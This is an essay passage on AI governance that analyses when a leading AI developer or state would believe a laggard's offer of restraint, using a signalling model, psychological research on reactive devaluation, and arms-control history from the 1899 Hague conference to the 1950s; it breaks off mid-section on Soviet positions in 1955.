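# How a trailing AI developer's proposal for restraint can become credible to the leaders

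## Why leaders doubt restraint proposed from behind

Restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) means committing not to build, test or deploy certain systems, or to do so more slowly. It can be a pause, a cap on the size of training runs or a joint slowdown, and a government or a company can propose it. Its supporters mostly argue that the most capable systems could escape human control or help someone build weapons, and that no developer will slow down while its rivals carry on.

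The *leader* is the party ahead in the capability that a proposal would restrain, and the *laggard*, or trailing party, is the one behind. When a laggard proposes restraint, the leader tends to believe that it wants time to catch up and that the talk of danger is a pretext. This *motive suspicion* is sometimes correct. A *sincere proposer* would keep the agreement and wants the danger reduced, even if it also gains from the deal. An *opportunistic proposer* would use the agreement to close the gap, by cheating or by working on whatever the agreement leaves free. Both make the same offer, so the leader can't tell them apart by the offer alone.

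### Why a halt usually helps whoever is behind

Suppose one country's best AI models are eight months ahead of another's, and both countries agree to stop training new ones for six months. If the trailing country cheats by continuing to work at full speed, it ends the halt two months behind.

But the laggard can gain without cheating at all. During the halt it can build data centers, hire people, study what the leader has published and copy what the leader's existing products do. The leader can do most of this too. It just gets less out of it, since nobody ahead of it has work worth copying. American officials think that copying of this kind already matters a great deal. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, which means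 training one model on another's answers. If the committee is right, a halt at the frontier gives the copier a target that stands still. (Once the copier arrived it would have nothing further to copy, so the halt would buy it parity and not a lead. Few leaders will find that comforting.)

By accepting restraint, the leader also gives up the lead it expected to gain. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened controls on chip exports and stopped distillation. On this view, an advantage compounds because more computing power lets researchers run more experiments and find better methods, and better models help build their successors. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will count a freeze as a loss even if every party honors it.

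The size of the leader's loss depends on what it thinks is at stake. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite writers who think that the first state to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could take over the world. They also quote President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On that view, losing even a month could decide the outcome. Rendall et al. think that racing is a mistake, however, and judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right about China, the case for suspicion is weaker, but a laggard would still gain from a halt.

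A halt can also hurt the laggard by locking it into second place when it was quickly closing the gap. The Soviet Union feared something like this after the United States presented the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one study's conclusion that Moscow rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. To judge whom a halt favors, a leader therefore has to estimate how the gap would have changed without one. If the gap would have grown, the laggard has a selfish reason to propose a halt whether or not it fears the technology, and the offer alone gives the leader little evidence of whether fear or self-interest motivated it.

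### Good motives and a sound agreement

People who argue about these offers often confuse whether the proposer's motives are good with whether the agreement would hold even if they were not.

A government's motives for promising to slow down may not predict whether it will comply. A sincere government may still break its promise because its companies evade the rule or the next government drops it. A government that signs only to catch up may comply for years if it expects the other side to spot a violation quickly and resume development. In that case, the leader gets the restraint it wanted without having to trust the other government.

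Motives still matter even with good checks, though, because an opportunistic proposer may be able to benefit from a halt without cheating. Inspectors can report a forbidden training run, but they would have no violation to report if a laggard spent the halt building chip factories that the agreement permits.

Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that a freeze requires each side to give up an advantage on faith, and so fails as soon as one side suspects the other of defecting. To avoid this problem, he prefers limits that benefit each party whatever its rival does, such as a rule that a human must authorize lethal force, or a direct line between governments for crises. The direct line seems a good example, but the rule about lethal force is less convincing. Rendall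 and colleagues point out that automated nuclear decision-making might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a state has a reason to break the rule even though an accident would hurt it too. Neither limit restricts how fast anyone builds more capable models, so a party that wants a pause still has to deal with the suspicion of defection.

### Three degrees of being believed

It's also unclear what it means for a leader to "believe" an offer. At the least, officials study the text and answer it on its merits instead of dismissing it as propaganda. A leader that goes further sends negotiators with the authority to bargain over terms. The strongest response is to match the offer with restraint of the leader's own. Studying a proposal takes a few people some weeks, while matching it means giving up something the leader could have built.

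All three are actions a leader takes, and they only roughly reflect what it thinks. A leader may negotiate with a partner it considers a liar because its allies or voters want talks. It may also be quite sure the laggard is sincere and still refuse, because an honest offer can be a bad deal for the leader.

Anthropic's position shows how a leading developer might respond to a Chinese offer of restraint today. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic supported dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety, but held that such engagement is most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities, and that the main task is to avoid making it easier to catch up. People who hold this view would probably listen to a Chinese proposal but would be much less likely to match it. The view matters in practice because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Beijing had an exchange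 about restraint in September 2026.

Anthropic's doubts rest partly on how Chinese developers behave. It reported that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cited an American government test in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. These findings are real evidence about whether Chinese laboratories act on the danger, but weaker evidence about the government that would make the offer. Anthropic also competes with those laboratories and gains from the export controls it asks for. It acknowledged that growing numbers of researchers in China's laboratories and policy circles worry about safety.

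### Who trails whom in late 2026

China trails the United States by a wide margin in *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated in November 2026 that the site has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a unit of compute). That is roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's underlying data entry, *Huawei Horinger*, projects a capacity of 141,000 H100s for early 2028, which would still leave the site far behind Colossus 2.

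In *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026), the analyst Dan Wang put the American advantage in total compute at roughly seven to one. The gap in chip production is wider, with Somala and Bye (2026) estimating in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Anthropic cited an analysis in which Huawei's output falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. If that is right, the compute gap is growing, and China would gain from a freeze on compute that everyone honored.

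The models themselves are much closer in quality. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper figure. The best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are Chinese. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best open-weight model scores about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

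Test scores give a less steady picture of the gap. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. On the version released on October 27, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and the leader at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. On the previous version, which used different tests, the best open-weight model had trailed by only 3 points. In the new index, 60% of the weight comes from tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train on. Earlier in October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, cited a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A reader in Washington who accepts the smaller figure will worry that any halt would let China catch up, while one who accepts the larger may think the US can pause for a few months.

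Companies trail one another too. In November Anthropic's newer model led the Intelligence Index with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The October ranking implies a score of 50 at most for a separate Meta model, Muse Wonder Full. If Meta called for a cap on training runs, Anthropic and OpenAI would have much the same reason to question its motives as Washington has to question Beijing's.

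A party that is behind in one area may well be ahead in another. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on one of the nine evaluations, a test of coding work. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a Chinese boom in electricity supply that could help narrow the AI gap. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues more generally that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress. A freeze on training frontier models would leave all of these advantages in place. So a leader considering an offer should ask what the proposer is behind in and what the offer would leave it free to do.

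### Why arms control is the usual comparison

Most of the evidence on how states make and doubt offers of restraint comes from arms control, and nuclear weapons are the most common example. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. In these works, the two technologies are similar because both have civilian and military uses, could harm whole societies, and are subject to intense rivalry between great powers.

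The comparison with missile programs is limited because states run those programs, whereas companies build most frontier AI. A government that promises restraint must therefore make its companies comply, and a company can promise restraint only for itself. Governments have some power to force compliance. Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recounts that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, which the company could do only by disabling them for everyone.

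AI also "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles," as Rendall and colleagues put it, though that is truer of models than of the buildings that house them. Cottier and Bye made their estimate of the Huawei site from satellite images they bought. They identified the cooling units and worked out how much heat those units could remove, which gave them the power that the computers inside could draw. Huawei's chip sales then suggested which chips were drawing it. They could even tell from colored ghosts in the images that some fans were turning. Still, their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, a factor of almost four, and satellite images can't show what the chips are computing.

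Hatz argues that such differences don't ruin the comparison, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Nuclear history is probably a better guide to why leaders distrust offers of restraint than to how inspections would work. A leader doubts a laggard's offer because of their relative positions, and that problem is much the same for warheads and AI models.

A laggard can persuade a leader to act on its offer in three ways. It can send signals of its motives, which are acts that would be too great a sacrifice for a proposer that only wanted to catch up. It can accept verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement, so the leader can sign without first judging the laggard's motives. If even an honest agreement would leave one party worse off, the other can offer a side payment, which is something of value outside the restraint itself.

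## Working out what an offer reveals

A leader that receives an offer of restraint may never know whether the proposer is sincere, but it can work out how sure it needs to be before accepting and what would make the risk worth taking.

### The acceptance condition

Let *p* be the leader's probability that the proposer is sincere. Let *G* be what the leader gains if both sides keep the agreement, and *L* what it loses if the proposer exploits it. The leader may also receive a side payment worth *S*, which it keeps in either case. Accepting makes sense when

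*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* + *S* ≥ 0

Solving for *p* gives the confidence the leader needs, (*L* − *S*)/(*G* + *L*). If the leader would lose three times as much from being exploited as it would gain from a kept agreement, and there is no side payment, it has to be 75% sure that the agreement will be kept.

The leader measures *G* and *L* relative to refusing the offer, which would let the race go on as before. Refusing leaves the risks of the race in place, so a leader that thinks the race could end in catastrophe should put a high value on *G* and will need less confidence in the proposer. If *G* equals *L*, 50% confidence is enough. A leader that thinks the danger is imaginary has a *G* of about zero, so even a proposer it trusts almost completely can't persuade it without a side payment.

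The formula has only two types of proposer, so a careful leader should lower *p* to account for governments that mean well but can't do what they propose.

### A worked example

Suppose *p* is 0.30, *G* is 1, *L* is 3 and there is no side payment. Accepting is worth 0.30 − 2.10 = −1.80, so the leader refuses.

Then the laggard publicly proposes a halt. Suppose that 30 of 100 possible laggards are sincere and 70 are opportunistic, and that 90% of the sincere ones and 80% of the opportunists would make this proposal. That gives 27 sincere proposers and 56 opportunistic ones, so the proposal raises *p* only from 0.30 to 27/83, or about 0.33. It has little effect because it is close to *cheap talk*, a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is sincere.

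The leader can learn more from a *costly signal*, which an opportunist would lose too much by copying. For example, the laggard might stop its own largest training run before asking the leader for anything. If 60% of sincere laggards would do this but only 10% of opportunists, the leader faces 18 sincere proposers and 7 opportunistic ones, so *p* rises to 0.72. Accepting is then worth 0.72 − 0.84 = −0.12, so the leader still refuses, though only just.

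If inspectors could also catch exploitation early enough to halve the loss, accepting would be worth 0.72 − 0.42 = +0.30. A small side payment would also make accepting worthwhile.

| What the laggard offers | *p* | *L* | *S* | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare proposal | 0.325 | 3 | 0 | −1.70 |
| Bare proposal with verification | 0.325 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Costly step | 0.72 | 3 | 0 | −0.12 |
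| Costly step with a side payment | 0.72 | 3 | 0.2 | +0.08 |
| Costly step with verification | 0.72 | 1.5 | 0 | +0.30 |

Verification alone fails here because the leader still thinks the proposer is probably an opportunist. Inspectors would have to cut the loss by about 84% for the bare proposal to succeed.

These percentages are invented, and a real leader would have to guess them. The result depends heavily on how often opportunists would take the costly step. If 20% of them would take it instead of 10%, *p* reaches only 0.56 and even the verified offer is worth −0.09. Officials may disagree about an offer because they disagree about that number. The leader also learns something when a laggard declines to take the step. Under the original 10% assumption, *p* then falls to 0.16, but not to zero, because 40% of sincere laggards would also decline.

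### How large the loss might be

*L* is hard to estimate for AI. A crude method is to count one month of lost lead for every month that a cheating laggard works through a halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, so diffusion slows as the follower gets closer. Gan assumed a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, taking both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model implies that this follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. If this is roughly right, the crude method overstates the loss.

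How fast a follower catches up depends heavily on its compute, though. With as much compute as the leader, the same follower catches up in 4.4 months. China has perhaps a seventh of America's compute, so on this model it would be a less risky partner in a halt than an American company that was six months behind but had data centers as large as the leader's.

The loss also grows while a halt lasts. Companies keep installing chips even if nobody trains a frontier model, so a secret program started later would reach the frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating, and from month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, while doubling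 the price rules out cooperation from the start. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, and the exact months deserve little trust. But the direction of the effect seems sound, so a leader should repeat the calculation periodically even if its opinion of the follower hasn't changed.

### When a signal separates the two types

Why would an opportunist turn down a step that a sincere proposer would take? Say that the step costs *c*. Winning the leader's agreement is worth *A* to a sincere proposer and *E* to an opportunistic one. The sincere proposer takes the step if *A* is at least *c*, and the opportunist refuses if *E* is less than *c*. The step therefore separates them when

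*E* < *c* ≤ *A*

If the proposer would lose less than *E* by taking the step, both types take it and the leader learns nothing. If the proposer would lose more than *A*, neither type takes it. If *E* is at least as large as *A*, no size of loss will lead only sincere proposers to take the step. In practice, signals separate the types only partly, because gains vary among both sincere proposers and opportunists.

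A proposer that is further behind usually needs a costlier signal, because an opportunist in its position would have more to gain. Suppose that closing one month of the gap is worth 0.5 to an opportunist, and that reducing the danger is worth 6 to a sincere proposer. For a laggard four months behind, *E* is 2, and a step costing 3 is convincing. At eight months *E* is 4, so that step no longer tells the leader anything and the laggard has to find one that costs more than 4. At twelve months *E* reaches 6 and the window closes. (A sincere laggard would like a smaller gap too, which raises *A* a little.)

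This stops being true once the gap is larger than anyone could close during the agreement. If a six-month halt lets a cheat gain at most six months, *E* never goes above 3, however far behind the cheat started. A developer that is far behind might therefore do better to propose a short halt first, although that would also reduce the danger less.

Distance may also lower *p*, the leader's starting estimate of the probability that the proposer is sincere. If *p* is 0.30, the leader reaches the required 0.75 only if sincere proposers are at least seven times as likely as opportunists to take the step. If *p* is 0.15, they must be at least seventeen times as likely.

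The best way around these limits is a step that sets an opportunist back more than it does a sincere proposer. A laggard that really wants to stop training larger models loses little by stopping early, while an opportunist loses the months it was hoping to gain.

The leader's reputation also affects the offers it receives. How much a proposer will give up to show it is serious depends on how likely it thinks the leader is to agree. If it thinks the leader will agree half the time, it will give up at most half of *A*. A leader that everyone considers immovable will therefore receive mostly offers that required no sacrifice, which it may take as proof that nobody is serious.

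### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can make a message costly. It can sink costs by spending something up front, as when it mobilizes troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, typically because voters or rival politicians would punish it. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

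A sunk cost falls on sincere and opportunistic proposers alike, so it has to be between *E* and *A*. A tied hand imposes no penalty on a proposer that keeps its promise. Call the penalty for a breach *T*, and suppose the leader would detect a breach half the time. An opportunist then expects to lose half of *T*, so a penalty of more than twice *E* makes cheating unprofitable. A sincere laggard can accept a very large penalty, since it expects to incur it only if it breaks the agreement by accident or a later government abandons the agreement. This makes tied hands attractive for a proposer far behind. But the penalty applies only to breaches, so it can't deter an opportunist from catching up by permitted means.

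Fearon was mainly interested in threats, but Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the same ideas to reassurance. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that sunk costs work badly when exploiting trust would bring an enormous gain. An aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, because it also gets the chance to dominate (*E* is larger than *A*), so it will accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would. In their case the leader is doing the reassuring, but a laggard faces the same difficulty if the leader believes that whoever wins the AI race could take over the world.

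Patell and Guest also doubt that tied hands would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it, and a state with overwhelming power might not care what other governments thought. Beijing's domestic audience also has few ways to punish it.

Patell and Guest take two more kinds of cost from the political scientist Kai Quek. Installment costs, like the upkeep of a foreign base, fall due later whatever the government does, and they fail for the same reason as sunk costs. A government pays reducible costs up front but can recover them by behaving in a certain way. For example, a state could place assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its word. This doesn't require angry voters or a good reputation, and Patell and Guest count it among the more promising options. However, states have little experience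 with it, and the deposit might have to be huge.

A signal can also go out of date, because governments change and the people in them change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. If a laggard's president shuts down a training program this year, the leader learns something about this president but less about the next one.

But they point out that an adversary unsure whether total dominance is possible needs much less reassurance. The acceptance condition implies the same for a leader judging a laggard. If the leader doubts that exploitation would be disastrous, *L* is smaller and a modest signal may be enough.

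### Reassurance by taking a risk

A signal can be informative without wasting anything. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Andrew Kydd developed the theory further in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

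In the two-round version of the model, a state that cooperates in the first round risks being exploited. It benefits at once if the other side cooperates too, and either way the other side learns something about it before the second round. A trustworthy state takes this risk because it values cooperation highly. An untrustworthy state would rather exploit the other side immediately, unless so little is at stake in the first round that it prefers to cooperate and wait for the second round to exploit the other side.

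The opening step needs to be big enough that an opportunist would be very reluctant to take it, but small enough that a sincere proposer would survive if the leader ignored it. For a trailing AI developer, that might mean delaying one important model by a few months and inviting the leader to match the delay. Giving up frontier work altogether would be more convincing, but hardly any government would risk it.

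Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments (*Signaling under the Security Dilemma*). They found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts, with a qualification about how often cooperation followed. The results are encouraging for the model's basic logic, but people in a laboratory play for small stakes and don't have decades of hostility behind them.

### The same proposal from a different author

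In the model, a leader judges the terms of an offer separately from who made it, but psychologists have good evidence that people often don't. The tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it is called reactive devaluation. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described it in 1988, and Ross (1995) later wrote a chapter on it, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*.

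In their first experiment, Stillinger and her co-authors asked pedestrians in the United States about a proposal for drastic nuclear arms cuts by both superpowers. The proposal was the same for everyone, but the researchers varied who had supposedly made it. When they credited President Ronald Reagan, 90% of respondents said it favored the United States or was even-handed. The figure was 80% when they credited a group of unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they credited the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

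Some of that drop is reasonable. A passer-by can't easily judge an arms treaty, and Gorbachev was unlikely to propose something bad for his own country. If what helps Moscow tends to hurt Washington, his name is evidence about the terms. But the inference can go badly wrong. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies of the effect. In one, Israeli Jews read a real peace plan that Israelis had written, and rated it lower if they thought it came from the Palestinians. Apparently the effect doesn't require a foreign author. In another study, Jewish "hawks" thought a proposal from Israel's own dovish government was relatively bad for their people and good for the other side, while "doves" did not.

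A leader that marks down *G* because of who made the offer risks counting the same suspicion twice, since it has already allowed for the proposer's likely motives in *p*. It can then reject an offer that it ought to accept. In the worked example, cutting *G* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the value of the verified offer from +0.30 to −0.06.

### The image of inherent bad faith

Prejudice can also change how a leader reads a costly signal. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, assumed that decision-makers act on their image of another state, whether or not it is accurate. He studied John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Dulles took Soviet hostility as a sign of what the Soviet Union was like, and tended to attribute friendlier behavior to weakness. Scholars call this an "inherent bad faith" image.

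In terms of the model, Dulles thought that an opportunist in trouble would make the same concessions as a sincere government. If both types would take a step 60% of the time, the step leaves *p* at 0.30, however much the government gives up by taking it. This belief can be reasonable about any single concession, because weak states do make concessions. But a leader who applies it to every concession can't count anything the other side does in its favor. One way to tell prejudice from ordinary caution is to ask officials in advance what act would change their minds, since those who can't name one probably aren't weighing evidence.

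Even this image can eventually change. Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* found that President Dwight Eisenhower and Dulles revised their view of the Soviet Union, but only in 1956, after years of change following Stalin's death.

A laggard's offer of restraint is especially easy to dismiss because the laggard is, by definition, weaker in the capability at issue. If China paused its largest training runs, officials in Washington could say that it was short of chips anyway. A concession in an area where China is strong, such as its open-weight models, would be harder to dismiss.

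### What to do about a biased audience

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) used the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to study who responds to costly signals. Its two survey experiments on the American public found that the people most likely to update their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, and that costly signals pushed opinion further apart. Officials with access to intelligence might behave differently, though not necessarily better. In a large experiment on judging an adversary's resolve, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups updated less than individuals did after receiving new information. Resolve is not the same as sincerity, but governments make these judgments in groups, and the result suggests that a laggard should avoid opening with an empty gesture that it plans to improve on later.

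A proposer can change whose name is on an offer. *The impact of third-party communications on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations* (1999) compared how Israeli Jews responded to the same appeal from an American and from a Palestinian. The appeal was more effective from the American, by an amount that depended on whether the listener was a hawk or a dove. A trailing developer could likewise let a neutral government present its plan, or accept something the leader once proposed. It should choose a messenger that the leader's hawks respect, given how Israeli hawks reacted to their own government.

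Precise wording probably helps too. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues explored whether people devalue an adversary's plan partly because they interpret its terms differently. If they do, a vague promise of "responsible development" is easier to interpret in a hostile way than a stated limit on the compute of a training run.

The proposer can also ask the leader which step would be convincing. If American officials name one beforehand, it will be more awkward for them to dismiss that step as propaganda once China has taken it.

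Some hawks won't raise *p* at all. To persuade them without improving their opinion of it, the proposer has to change other terms in the formula. At a *p* of 0.30, it needs either a side payment of 1.80 or verification that cuts the loss by about 86%. Both are a lot to ask, and inspection strong enough to cut the loss that much may expose secrets that the inspected party needs for its own security.

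Writing a proposal in parts that can stand alone may also help. After more than a month of internal debate, Reagan answered only the first part of Gorbachev's January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive. A leading developer that rejects a whole package may still accept one part, and if both sides keep that agreement, the leading developer will have better evidence about the proposer than it had before.

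## Offers that leaders refused, 1898 to 1964

Between 1898 and 1964, trailing powers made at least four major offers of restraint that the leading powers turned down. The leaders usually doubted the proposer's motives, but they also had other reasons, and in 1955 doubt probably wasn't the main one. A laggard needs to know which reason it faces, because a costly signal can ease doubts about its motives but won't persuade a leader that would dislike the agreement even if everyone kept it.

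### The Tsar's freeze

In August 1898 Russia's foreign minister, Mikhail Muraviev, gave foreign diplomats a message from Tsar Nicholas II calling for a conference on armaments. The American envoy's telegram to Washington, *Mr. Hitchcock to Mr. Day*, described the subject as "decreased armaments". But according to Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, Russia wanted only to stop armaments from growing, leaving existing levels and the balance of power unchanged.

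Muraviev set out the details in a second circular in January 1899, which Econlib's *Part III, Note A, The Czar and Disarmament* reprints. *Hague Conferences* summarizes its eight points. The first four proposed a freeze on the size and budgets of armed forces, possibly followed by cuts, and a ban on weapons more advanced than those in use. The other four mostly concerned the laws of war. Russia offered no way to check compliance.

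Russia trailed Germany and France in field artillery. Both had improved guns that Russia and its likely enemy, Austria-Hungary, had not yet bought. The Russian war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, suggested that the two empires agree not to buy them. He reasoned that if both did, neither would gain an advantage over the other and both would be poorer.

Sergei Witte, Russia's finance minister, thought that Austria, which was ahead, would never believe such an offer. He expected officials in Vienna to decide either that Russia was nearly bankrupt, and buy the guns to force it to spend, or that Russia was saving money for a secret attack. He suggested addressing the proposal to every country so that Austria would not feel singled out. A 1907 newspaper story in the collection of the National Library of New Zealand traces the conference to this exchange. The story probably came from a journalist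 friend of Witte's, and it may exaggerate his part.

But a report from the time supports the part about money. In September 1898 France's military attaché wrote that the cost of heavy artillery had horrified Witte, and that Russia would save a great deal if other powers gave up their technical lead. He added that the chief of the general staff had calculated that money saved on soldiers could build strategic railways, which would increase Russia's power to attack. A freeze on armies would have left Russia free to build the railways. (The attaché was trying to reassure Paris that its ally hadn't turned pacifist, so he had a reason to make the Russians sound hard-headed.)

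The Tsar may have been sincere. Hucker (2015), in *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy*, writes that the Tsar was responding to a six-volume book by Ivan Bloch, who argued that the next great war would be long and would bankrupt the countries that fought it. The historian Carlton Hayes, in a passage excerpted on Econlib, puts more weight on Witte's practical concerns, and EBSCO suggests that the Tsar was perhaps more idealistic than his ministers. These accounts are compatible, because the Tsar could have backed the circular out of worry about war while his ministers backed it to save money. But the Tsar's idealism doesn't seem to have guided policy for long. Istyagin, a Russian historian working from new archive material, found that Russia dropped its own disarmament project at the Hague and that the Tsar later opposed limits on arms.

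Other governments guessed much of this without seeing the archives. According to Hucker, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany said that Russia wanted relief from military costs that stopped it from keeping pace. In December 1898 The Spectator passed on a report that the Tsar had been shocked by new financial demands, including an estimated £12 million for quick-firing guns, a figure the magazine thought exaggerated. Austrians had the most to gain from a freeze, but Witte had been right to doubt that they would welcome it. The Spectator reported the following month that even Austrian newspapers called it unpractical, and that one of them had concluded that Russia must be expecting a war.

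A freeze at existing levels would have let Germany keep its guns and Britain its fleet, but the leaders would have lost the ability to keep outspending poorer rivals. By inviting everyone, Witte avoided singling out Austria, but he also brought in several powers with an advantage to protect. Britain's War Office feared the proposal was a ruse to weaken the navy so that other European powers could combine against it. The Americans said their navy could not shrink. French newspapers objected that disarmament meant giving up hope of recovering the provinces Germany had taken in 1871.

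The governments went to The Hague anyway in May 1899, partly out of respect for the Tsar and partly because the idea was popular. More than a million people had signed a petition organized by a women's league. Britain sent able diplomats but had ruled out arms reduction almost immediately, so they had little to negotiate on that subject. The conference agreed to set up a voluntary court of arbitration and spent most of its time on the laws of war. In 1900 Russia adopted a quick-firing gun of its own.

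### A ban before inspectors

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was working to build one. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control on June 14. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after a system of control was working. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of an official American history, an earlier draft by American officials had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow. Baruch insisted that violators be punished without fail, and he wanted no country to be able to veto the punishment in the Security Council.

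Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order by proposing a treaty that would first ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. Governments would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the National Library of New Zealand. They would consider measures to ensure compliance only after the ban was in force. The draft treaty, the UN's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), was three pages long.

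The checks Gromyko offered were weak. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reported in July 1946 that each government would punish violators within its own borders. A Soviet government that cheated would therefore have had to prosecute itself. According to an American chronology held by ICAAD, a human rights group, Moscow also insisted on keeping its veto over any system of control.

The United States would have borne most of the risk, because it would have destroyed a weapon that everyone knew it had in exchange for a promise from a country whose secret work nobody could inspect. Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, replied that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and bacterial weapons in 1925, yet all the major states had gone on researching them and had built up large stocks. He saw little reason to expect a ban alone to work better for atomic bombs.

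But the order of steps in Baruch's plan put the risk on the Soviet Union. It would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Without a veto, it would also have depended on other governments' votes to protect it from punishment, and those governments mostly sided with Washington. Smith (1946), a telegram from the American embassy in Moscow published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, mentions delegates announcing their governments' approval of Baruch's proposals. In December the 12-member commission endorsed the essentials of the American plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. The vote probably did nothing to persuade Moscow that it could do without a veto.

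It is unclear whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a fairer plan. Holloway (2020), in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, introduces documents from Joseph Stalin's files, most of them from the last three months of 1946. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes from this collection that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. That is consistent with either a government that only wanted time to build a bomb or one that would have liked a deal but expected never to get it.

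Historians of the American side also disagree. One study that Hatz reviews attributes the plan's failure to several causes, including Cold War tensions, secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. According to the same study, influential people seriously considered giving up the American monopoly. If so, the United States did want some form of restraint, and the order of the steps was a real obstacle.

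Governments can deal with that obstacle by disarming in stages. Each side gives up something at each stage, and inspectors are in place before the next one begins, so neither side has to take the whole risk first. Britain and France proposed such a plan in June 1954, and it led to the most surprising refusal of the four.

### When the laggard accepted the leader's terms

According to ICAAD's chronology, the Soviet Union at first rejected the Anglo-French plan, then on September 30, 1954 accepted it as a basis for a treaty. In February 1955 it again demanded the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks. *The Decade Under Khrushchev 1954-1964* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the American arms control agency, covers these months under the heading "Oscillation". Western diplomats had reason to wonder how long the next Soviet position would last.

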